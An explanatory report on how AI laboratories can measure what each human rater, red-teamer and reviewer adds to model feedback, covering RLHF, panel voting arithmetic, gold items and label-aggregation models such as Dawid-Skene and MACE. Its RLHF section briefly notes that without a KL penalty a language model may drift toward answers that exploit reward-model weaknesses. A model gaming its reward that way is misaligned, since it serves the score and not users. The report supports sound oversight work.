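# Measuring how much each human rater, red-teamer and reviewer adds to AI feedback

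## What human overseers do, and why accuracy is not the same as added value

Human feedback is a standard part of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. People compare a model's answers, look for faults and check one another's work, and developers use their judgments to train the next version. AI laboratories buy this work from thousands of people at a time. They have to decide whom to keep, what to pay and how many people to put on each item, and these decisions all depend on how much one person adds to what the others already supply. The most accurate people often add the most, but a person can be right 80% of the time and still add nothing.

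In this report, an *overseer* is a rater, a red-teamer or a reviewer. A *rater* labels, scores or compares model outputs. Fortune (2026) reports that contractors at Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, grade a model's attempt at a financial memo or legal brief against a detailed rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer contains. A *red-teamer* tries to make a model fail so that developers can fix the failure. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), a profile of the company for investors, lists red-teaming, evaluation and writing preference data among the tasks for which laboratories need experts. A *reviewer* checks the work of raters, red-teamers or AI systems.

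In practice these jobs overlap with each other and with writing. A Chinese-language account of the industry, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a list of criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The project stopped two days after she joined. On her next project she was a rater, scoring real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Projects this short leave an employer little data for judging anyone's work.

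### The size and cost of the workforce

Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), puts the company's network at more than five million experts and its valuation at $20 billion. About 30,000 contractors work in a given week, by the company's own count in 凤凰网. Together they receive more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which comes to roughly $133 each.

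Most of what the laboratories pay goes to the people doing the work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and that it passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. By June, its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, so the payroll figure is plausible.

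Pay rates differ widely between people. In October 2026 recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts the top of the market at $1,000 an hour. Rates also differ between platforms for what looks like the same work. On 4 December 2026 AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Roles grouped together can differ considerably in difficulty, and advertised rates may not match what workers are paid. Still, a laboratory paying the higher rate has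 reason to check whether it gets better feedback for the extra $276 an hour.

### From one comparison to a trained model

The best-known use of this labour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) breaks it into four steps. First, people rank a model's possible outputs. If several people ranked the same outputs, developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority rule. They then use the resulting rankings to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. Finally, they use its scores to train the language model.

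*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a single comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer and selects it with one click. The dataset records the prompt *x*, the preferred answer *y*₁ and the rejected answer *y*₂.

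To build the reward model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and add one that produces a single number, the score *r*(*x*, *y*). A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the clicks:

P(rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would leave every probability unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log σ(gap) over all comparisons.

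That formula also determines how strongly one click changes the gap between two scores. The slope of log σ at a gap *d* is 1 − σ(*d*). If the reward model already puts Ramaphosa two points ahead, the rater's correct click widens the gap with a strength of only 0.12, compared with 0.5 if the scores had been level. A mistaken click on Zuma would have moved the gap in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.88, about seven times that of the correct click. When the reward model already scores a pair correctly, another correct label therefore changes little, while a careless one does noticeable damage.

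In the last step the language model produces answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the earlier version of the model:

maximise: average reward − τ × (distance from the earlier version)

The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model may drift toward answers that exploit weaknesses of the reward model and are no better for users. An error in the ratings can therefore grow at this stage. The reward model scores answers that no rater read, and the click on Ramaphosa affects them only through its small share in the fitted scores. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate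 reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they start from the same three-part records.

### What marginal value is

To give anyone credit, a laboratory first needs an *outcome measure*, the quantity it wants overseers to improve. It might be the share of correct labels or the number of confirmed faults. An overseer's *marginal value* is the change in that measure when the overseer joins or leaves a given pool. If *v*(*S*) stands for the outcome with pool *S*, the marginal value of person *i* is

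*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)

Three more familiar measures, accuracy, agreement and volume, often serve as proxies for marginal value. Accuracy is the share of items that a person gets right, and a laboratory can compute it without looking at anyone else in the pool. Agreement is how often a person's labels match other people's. Rating projects commonly check it with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance. Coyne argues that agreement is a reasonable test when raters are all aiming at one standard, whether the designers' own or an external fact, but the wrong test when they are supposed to represent a population whose members differ. Volume is the number of items or hours. None of the three compares the pool with and without the person, so none necessarily tracks marginal value.

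A small example shows how much a rater's accuracy and added value can differ. Raters A and B label items that have two possible answers, one of them correct. Each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. The laboratory combines the labels from a panel of people on each item by majority vote and breaks ties with a coin flip.

- Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items.
- Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.
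- They split on the remaining 32%, and the coin rescues half of those, or 16%.

The pair is therefore right on 64% + 16% = 80% of items, the same as A alone.

Now a third person joins, chosen from three candidates. C always copies A's label. D and E work independently. D is right 60% of the time, and E is right 80% of the time.

With C on the panel, A's label always has two of the three votes, so the panel is right exactly when A is right, on 80% of items. D or E can change the result only when A and B split, where the third vote replaces the coin, because two matching votes already form a majority. D settles 60% of the splits correctly, so the panel's accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 83.2%. E settles 80% of them correctly, so the accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 89.6%.

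| Third rater | Own accuracy | Average agreement with A and B | Panel accuracy | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, copies A | 80% | 84% | 80% | 0 points |
| D, independent | 60% | 56% | 83.2% | 3.2 points |
| E, independent | 80% | 68% | 89.6% | 9.6 points |

The agreement column follows from the same arithmetic. C matches A on every item and B on 68% (the 64% where A and B are both right plus the 4% where both are wrong), for an average of 84%. A laboratory that ranked C, D and E by agreement would put C first and D last. Ranking by accuracy would tie C with E, and ranking by volume would tie all three, since each labels every item.

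Partial copying reduces a rater's added value in proportion. A rater with E's skill who copies A on two-thirds of the items and judges the rest independently adds 3.2 points, the same as D. Raters can also duplicate each other's errors unintentionally. If they all misread the same line of the instructions, they will make the same mistakes, and the panel will lose much of the benefit of having several raters.

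### The same person in a different pool

The figures in the table are for a pool that contains A and B. C's labels are identical to A's, so they added nothing to that pool. If C instead joins a panel with B and E, without A, the same labels raise the panel's accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, because nobody else on the panel submits them.

The value a rater adds also depends on the size of the panel, even when skill stays the same. If every rater is independent and right 80% of the time, the third raises the panel's accuracy by 9.6 points, to 89.6%, and the fifth by only 4.6 points, to 94.2%. The second and fourth add nothing under this voting rule, because an even panel can tie and breaking ties with a coin toss wastes the extra information. B still contributes, because E's 9.6 points depend on B being there to split with A, so dividing the credit between them takes more than one subtraction.

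How much a red-teamer finds also depends on the model being tested. An expert who was helping to train OpenAI's o3 model found three or four linguistics tasks a week that it could not do, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. With GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, the same expert found one or two. This is one person's recollection, but the drop probably happened because the model had fewer gaps left rather than because the expert had become worse at linguistics. Any AI judge (a language model that rates in place of a person) that already labels the items also belongs in the pool, and a human whose labels match its labels adds little.

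### Three ways to add nothing

Input that adds nothing may be *noise*. In the example, a third rater who works independently with accuracy *q* has a marginal value of 0.32 × (*q* − 0.5). At *q* = 50% this is zero, because the rater does no better than the coin they replace. Below 50% it is negative, so a rater who is right 40% of the time lowers the panel's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Such a rater may be careless or may be a capable person working outside their field, and the formula gives the same value in both cases.

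Input may also be *redundant*, like C's. Redundant labels can be excellent, but the pool already contains their information. Better training for the rater would therefore not help, though moving the rater to items that nobody else has labelled might help a great deal.

Feedback may also be *gamed*, meaning that the overseer aims for the score instead of judging the item. If a laboratory pays for agreement, a rater can earn the bonus by guessing what most people will click. If it pays by the item, a rater can save time by pasting in a chatbot's verdict, and some contractors have lost their jobs for doing so. Gamed labels are often noise or copies, so a laboratory that looks only at the labels may mistake them for honest errors or honest agreement. If the bonus rule changes, a rater who is gaming it will start to produce whatever the new rule rewards, whereas a confused rater will stay confused.

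## Choosing the outcome and assigning work so that credit can be separated

A laboratory can measure its raters' work in the labels themselves, in the reward model or in the finished language model. Labels are easy enough to check separately for each person. Testing the finished model is closer to measuring what the laboratory wants, but the laboratory can rarely tell from the results who caused a change. For red-teamers and reviewers, the laboratory can also count the faults they find.

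### Agreement with expert labels

The most direct outcome is how often a panel's combined label matches an expert's. A laboratory should compare this match rate with and without each rater, because scoring each rater's own labels would give full credit to a rater who copies others.

Expert labels are expensive. Experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks. Recruiters were offering physicists $170 an hour in October 2026, and at that rate 100 such comparisons would cost more than $17,000.

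Experts also disagree with one another, on 29% of GDPval's comparisons. Suppose that every comparison has one correct answer and that experts err independently, each with accuracy *e*. Two of them agree on *e*² + (1 − *e*)² of the items, so 71% agreement implies an accuracy of about 82%. A rater with accuracy *q* then matches an expert on this share of items:

0.5 + (2*e* − 1) × (*q* − 0.5)

When *e* is 82%, a 10-point difference between two raters' accuracy shrinks to about 6.5 points of agreement, and the laboratory needs more than twice as many items to detect it.

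How much experts agree depends heavily on the question. In *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 99.8% of the time, because the rubrics used objective checks such as computed values and required fields. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics, and only 46.7% of their pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other. Agreement with an expert is a good outcome for work that can be checked objectively, but on matters of taste it penalises raters who reasonably disagree with the expert.

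### A reward model's accuracy

A laboratory can instead train a reward model on the pool's comparisons and test it on held-out comparisons. This requires at least one training run per pool and held-out labels good enough to test against.

Earlier research established that bad labels measurably harm reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. For about a quarter of the pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected answer higher, despite having trained on the opposite label. Reward models trained only on the most doubtful fifth of the data did worse than guessing, and flipping those labels improved them. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) varied the error rate of simulated raters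 from 5% to 38%, as part of more than 12,000 runs. The standard Bradley-Terry method did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but a method based on ordinary classifiers deteriorated less as errors increased. The harm a careless rater does therefore depends partly on how the laboratory trains its reward model.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen HH-RLHF pairs. Swapping 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when 16% of the labels were swapped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. With half the labels swapped, their picks were no better than random ones, although the scores they gave their picks kept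 rising as the number of answers grew.

Replacing labels with random ones does less damage than swapping them, since a random label is sometimes right. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of labels with random ones lowered accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.3% to 80.4%, and replacing 50% lowered it to 75.7%. Systematic shifts in the ratings had little effect, which suggests that a consistently harsh rater may do less harm than an erratic one.

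Nobody knows exactly how many labels were wrong before these experiments began. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%, while Wang and colleagues' method flagged a quarter. The same paper puts the noise in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with both human and AI labels, at 1.4%.

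These effects come from large shares of the data, whereas one person usually supplies a small share. If one of 100 equally busy raters clicks at random, half of that person's labels are wrong, or 0.5% of the pool's. If the harm is proportional, Wu's figure implies a loss of about 0.045 percentage points of accuracy. For a reward model with 65% accuracy, the laboratory would need more than a million held-out comparisons to reduce the standard error of one accuracy figure to that size. Testing both versions of the model on the same comparisons would help, but random variation between training runs would remain.

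A more accurate reward model also may not produce a better language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and results when the reward model picks the best of 16 answers. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good results, and high scorers often failed when they came from a different model lineage from the model being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily yield stronger language models. A rater could therefore raise reward model accuracy without improving the finished model.

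### The finished model and confirmed faults

Human errors can damage a finished model. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training in which a program checks the model's answer against an answer key. They reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions and matching database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. In mathematics, where they controlled the error rate, accuracy was 1.5% lower with 10% of answers wrong and 9.8% lower with all of them wrong.

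Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers in one dataset and found that at least 16% were right. Some previous studies had used such data to conclude that this kind of training tolerates wrong answers well. Marking right answers as wrong would also undermine any scheme for scoring people, because it would penalise those who answer correctly.

It is hard to trace a change in the model to one person. Laboratories mix everyone's labels together, often with AI-generated data, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Humans Help LLMs* that judging an annotator reliably from the trained model alone is nearly impossible. Repeated training runs also differ when the data stay the same. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a spread between runs of about 1.6 points on tasks like those in training and 2.0 points on others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing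 only the random seed produced roughly twice as much variation as the error bar researchers usually quote. In *Why2Speak* (2026), one estimated effect changed sign from seed to seed.

Suppose one person writes 1% of an answer key and gets all of it wrong. On Zhu and Kang's figures, this might lower accuracy by about 0.15%. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1%, the laboratory would need about 360 runs with the person's answers and 360 without for the loss to reach twice its standard error. The laboratory could still use the finished model to compare two suppliers that each provide half the data.

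Confirmed faults are easier to attribute, because each report records who filed it. Someone has to reproduce each fault to confirm it, which is quickest when the rules state exactly what counts as a failure. The counts are usually small, so they are noisy. If a red-teamer averages nine confirmed faults a month and the faults arrive independently, the monthly count has a standard deviation of three, so a month with six may be due to chance. A plain count also ignores severity, duplicate reports and how many faults were left to find in the model.

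| Outcome | Main cost | Main source of noise | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's agreement with experts | Expert time, sometimes over an hour an item | Disagreement between experts | Reasonable differences of view |
| Reward model's accuracy | Training runs and held-out labels | One person's effect is tiny | Whether the final model improves |
| Finished model's behaviour | Many full training runs | Differences between identical runs | Who caused the change |
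| Confirmed faults | Reproducing each report | Small counts | Severity, duplicates, faults remaining |

A sensible way to measure raters is to score each one on expert-checked labels, and occasionally to test the finished model, for whole pools of raters, to check that better labels are improving it.

### Who gets which item

Scores on any outcome will mislead if some people get harder items. An expert might be right on 90% of ordinary items and 70% of hard ones, while a novice is right on 85% and 55%. A manager sensibly gives the expert mostly hard items, so they make up 80% of the expert's work but only 10% of the novice's. The expert's overall accuracy is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%, and the novice's is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 55% = 82%. The expert scores eight points lower despite being more accurate on both kinds of item.

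The same problem arose in a British clinical examination for physicians, which McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006) studied in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*. The most experienced UK examiners also helped to examine at overseas centres, where pass rates were often lower, so their average marks could make them look harsher than they were. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four people passed between 60% and 89% of web-browsing tasks at their first attempt, but they may not have had the same mix of sites and difficulty levels, so their pass rates do not reliably rank them.

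Random allocation removes this bias. A laboratory can still match work to expertise, for example by assigning physics questions at random among physicists. It can also route most items by difficulty and set aside a random tenth of the work for measurement.

### Connecting raters who never meet

Random allocation makes comparisons between raters fair on average, and having raters label the same items makes them more precise. When two people label the same item, its difficulty cannot explain why one is right and the other wrong. McManus and colleagues relied on this by studying an exam in which two examiners watched each candidate perform the same task and marked independently, so any consistent difference between their marks came from the examiners. If A examines with B, and B with C, an analyst can place all three on one scale. But if two groups of examiners never work together, shared candidates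 cannot be used to compare one group with the other. One examiner who works with both groups is enough to connect them, though only weakly.

*There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used a minimal version of such a network. Each of 99 raters judged four music samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first to form a ring. This design requires few ratings from each person, but comparisons between distant raters are imprecise. If errors on each link are independent and equally large, comparing people on opposite sides of the ring has about five times the error of comparing neighbours.

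*Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes a better design, which lists every possible pair of raters and gives items to each pair in turn. Twenty raters form 190 pairs, so with 1,900 items, each pair labels ten items and each rater labels 190. The same method works for panels of three or more.

Overlap also matters for statistical tests. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two AI models using 107,620 social media comments, which raters had labelled in batches of 20. When the simulation kept each batch with its own raters, the number of ratings needed to tell the models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. They tested only a few budgets, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

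Pairings should also vary over time. If two people always work together and the laboratory sees only their joint result, it cannot tell which one deserves the credit. Hockey statisticians had this problem with the twins Henrik and Daniel Sedin, who were almost always on the ice together. *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (2012) notes that ordinary regression has no unique answer when two players are never apart.

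### Gold items and hidden repeats

Gold items, which have trusted answers, let a laboratory score people without sending every label to an expert. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend items that have highly certain answers and look like ordinary work. Laboratories also need a large stock of them, because *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports that workers notice and flag gold items that recur from a small pool. Some employers also tie pay to gold items, which gives workers another reason to spot them.

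Gold items have clear answers, so they detect inattention better than they test fine judgment. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in score, the reward model's signal almost disappeared, whereas swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. A rater could therefore score perfectly on gold items and still make the errors on close pairs that most damage the reward model.

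Hidden repeats show the rater the same item twice, some time apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a rater who judges a share *η* of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On a careful judgment, the second answer differs from the first with probability *δ*/2. The two answers then match on this share of repeats:

0.5 + *η* × (1 − *δ*) / 2

With *δ* = 0.2, a rater who is always careful matches 90% of the time, and one who flips a coin matches 50% of the time. Comparing raters with an expert is a weaker way to tell the two apart on close calls. If the population, including experts, splits 70–30 on an item, the careful rater agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, against 50% for the coin-flipper. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater, even under optimistic assumptions. Repeated items need no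 expert, but they cannot detect a rater who makes the same mistake twice, so they work best alongside gold items.

### What to log

A laboratory cannot recover most of this information later, so it should store the following with every label:

- **Rater identity:** a permanent identifier that stays the same across projects, and the identifiers of the other people on the panel. Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often omit these.
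- **Item:** the version of the model that produced the answers, their order on the screen, and whether the item was gold or a repeat.
- **Allocation:** the rule that sent the item to this person, including the odds if the choice was random.
- **Time:** when the rater opened the item and when they submitted the label. Without this, nobody can check for changes over a session.
- **Interface and instructions:** the version of each. Otherwise a new default setting may look like a sudden change in the raters.
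- **What else the rater could see:** an AI's suggested label, other people's answers or a running score.
- **Revisions:** the original label as well as any later correction, so that the reviewer does not get the rater's credit or the rater the reviewer's.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) hypothesizes that people will correct fewer AI-suggested labels when corrections take more work, and that the first few suggestions will shape how much they trust the rest. If the second hypothesis is right, two equally able raters could get different scores because one saw better suggestions early on. For gold items, *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) adds three details to record: how the laboratory chose them, how often they appeared, and what score led to a worker's removal.

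### How many items it takes

Even with perfect gold items and random allocation, a score contains luck. If a rater's true accuracy is *q* and the laboratory checks *n* independent items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(*q* × (1 − *q*) / *n*)

If a rater is 80% accurate, the standard error of their measured accuracy is 4 percentage points on 100 gold items, 2 on 400 and 1 on 1,600, so halving the error takes four times as many items. The error is larger if the gold items resemble one another, because a rater who misunderstands one will probably miss the others too.

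The difference between two people's scores includes chance error from both. If one rater's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 82%, the weaker rater will score higher about 36% of the time after 100 gold items each, and about 7% of the time after 1,600 each. A laboratory needs about 6,300 items per person to have an 80% chance of detecting this two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 25,000 to detect a one-point difference. Giving both people the same items reduces these numbers, but usually not enough to make such fine distinctions practical.

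Ranking many people makes the problem worse. If 50 raters all have a true accuracy of 80% and each answers 100 gold items, the best will typically score about 89% and the worst about 71%. A laboratory that gave the top rater a bonus and dismissed the bottom one would be acting entirely on chance.

A common rule of thumb sets the number of gold items at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A person who labels 1,600 items would get 40 gold items, for a standard error of 6.3 points. Forty items may be enough to decide roughly how much weight to give someone's labels, but they are far too few to rank people who differ by a point or two. If each item takes an hour, as in GDPval, 1,600 gold items would take 40 working weeks. On most projects a laboratory can realistically separate a rater who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 80%, for which 100 gold items each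 are plenty. It should treat raters within a few points of each other as tied.

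## Estimating each rater's reliability with label-aggregation models

Gold items are too scarce to measure most people precisely, but raters who label the same items also provide evidence about one another. A label-aggregation model uses this overlap to jointly estimate each item's true label and each rater's reliability, without any trusted answers. Most versions assume that raters make mistakes independently, and if they don't, the model can rank the best raters as the least reliable.

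### Inferring accuracy from agreement

With three raters and two possible answers, a laboratory can work out everyone's accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose each rater is equally accurate on both answers and errs independently of the others. Let *a* = 2*q* − 1 be a rater's advantage over guessing, where *q* is the rater's accuracy. The advantage is 0 for someone who flips a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. If two raters agree on a share *g* of items, then 2*g* − 1 equals the product of their advantages. Three raters form three pairs, which is enough to solve for each person:

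*a*₁ = √[(2*g*₁₂ − 1) × (2*g*₁₃ − 1) / (2*g*₂₃ − 1)]

If raters A, B and D have true accuracies of 80%, 80% and 60%, A and B agree on 68% of items, and each agrees with D on 56%. The formula correctly gives A an advantage of √(0.36 × 0.12 / 0.12) = 0.6, which means an accuracy of 80%, and D an advantage of √(0.12 × 0.12 / 0.36) = 0.2, which means 60%.

The same pattern of agreement would appear if all three raters were usually wrong together. Analysts rule out this possibility by assuming that most raters do better than chance.

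### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard label-aggregation model extends this idea to any number of raters and labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for errors in patient records. It describes each rater with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true label. A cautious safety rater might have this one:

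| True label | Rater says "unsafe" | Rater says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 95% | 5% |
| Safe | 40% | 60% |

An "unsafe" label from this rater multiplies the odds that the answer is unsafe by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, while a "safe" label multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

Let π(*t*) be the share of items whose true label is *t*, and let *C*ⱼ(*t*, *k*) be the probability that rater *j* gives label *k* when the true label is *t*. If *y*ⱼ is the label that rater *j* gave to an item, the probability of all the labels on that item is

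P(labels) = Σₜ π(*t*) × ∏ⱼ *C*ⱼ(*t*, *y*ⱼ)

The sum covers every possible true label, since nobody knows which is correct. Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. The likelihood of the dataset is the product of these sums over all items. Fitting the model means finding the shares and confusion matrices that maximize this likelihood.

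No simple formula gives the answer, so analysts usually start from the majority vote and alternate between two steps:

1. **Estimate the labels.** For each item, multiply π(*t*) by the raters' probabilities for each possible true label, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
2. **Estimate the raters.** For each rater, recompute *C*ⱼ(*t*, *k*) as the share of items with true label *t* to which the rater gave label *k*, counting each item by its probability of having true label *t*. Recompute π(*t*) as the average of those probabilities.

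Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy says yes to an item, two raters with 60% accuracy say no, and yes and no are equally common as true answers. If the true answer is yes, the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 for yes, or 80%, even though the majority said no. At least six raters with 60% accuracy would have to say no before no became the more likely answer. In the next step, the 90% rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct label on this item, and each of the others gets 0.2.

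The laboratory repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure" because no round lowers the likelihood. It can settle on a solution that is not the best one, so careful analysts run it from several starting points. The model can be extended to cases where some raters skip some items, which the user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes as relatively straightforward. The model assumes that each item has one true label, so a rater with a legitimate minority view will look unreliable.

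### Hard items, guesses and harsh raters

The Dawid-Skene model has no term for difficulty, so a person who gets harder items may still look worse than a colleague who gets easy ones. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added one in a model called GLAD. If α is the rater's skill and β is the easiness of the item, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 62% of the time when β = 0.25. A rater with α = 0.5 is right 62% and 53% of the time, respectively. Hard items are therefore worse at distinguishing the two raters, and a mistake on a hard item lowers a rater's estimated skill less than a mistake on an easy one. A negative α describes someone who reliably gives the wrong answer, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and GLAD in effect reverses that person's labels.

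Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. They report 25 good labellers for every bad one, but majority vote would make that many errors only if the large majority of labellers were bad. In a real test, 20 online workers judged whether smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote, a difference of ten photographs.

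Other raters are careless rather than unskilled. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) treats each rater as either knowing the answer to an item or guessing. The model, MACE, estimates how often each rater guesses and which labels that rater favours when guessing. This catches raters whom accuracy alone would miss. If 90% of answers are safe, a rater who always clicks "safe" is 90% accurate. MACE should still put that rater's trustworthiness near zero, because the clicks do not depend on the item.

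On three language tasks, the trust scores from the best version of MACE correlated with raters' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91. Raw agreement with other raters correlated with it at 0.73 to 0.81, and Cohen's kappa at as low as 0.13. Label accuracy improved much less, from 90% to 93% on one task, from 93% to 94% on another, and not at all on the third.

Hovy and colleagues also warn that removing the rater with the lowest agreement always raises overall agreement, however good that person's work is. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing one low-scoring rater with a high-scoring one raised an agreement statistic from 0.396 to 0.465 on a dataset of Chinese news. The labels may also have become more accurate, but the higher agreement cannot establish that.

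When raters give scores instead of choosing labels, they also differ in how harsh they are. Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, separate a rater's harshness from the quality of the work. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use, the log-odds of giving a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1 are

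quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score *k*

Suppose a typical rater is equally likely to give a summary a 5 or a 6. A rater who is one unit more severe will choose the 6 in 27% of those cases. Each rater has a separate set of thresholds, which can reveal habits such as avoiding both ends of the scale.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries from an OpenAI study. Three raters were mostly severe, three were consistently lenient, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, an AI model trained on reference summaries ranked above one trained on human feedback, but adjusting the scores reversed their order. The order also reversed in a simpler statistical model with no terms for raters, so rater severity was not the only cause. The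 comparison included no trusted scores that could establish which ranking was right.

### Training on reliability-weighted labels

Better labels matter to a laboratory mainly if they produce a better model. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). This method uses the Dawid-Skene model to decide which of two answers is better, or whether they are tied. It drops the ties and trains on the remaining pairs, giving more weight to those on which reliable raters agree. At one setting of its weighting formula, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

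Huang and colleagues added RGPO to direct preference optimization (DPO) and two similar training methods, SimPO and IPO. They trained two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on two datasets and measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of a reference model. Compared with ordinary training, this win rate rose in 32 of 36 comparisons and fell in 4, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant.

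Ten of those 15 came from SimPO, which had performed badly on one dataset. There, SimPO training cut one model's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO raised it only to 25.6%. With the other two training methods, 5 of 24 comparisons improved significantly and 4 got worse. RGPO looks most useful as protection against a training method that handles noisy labels poorly.

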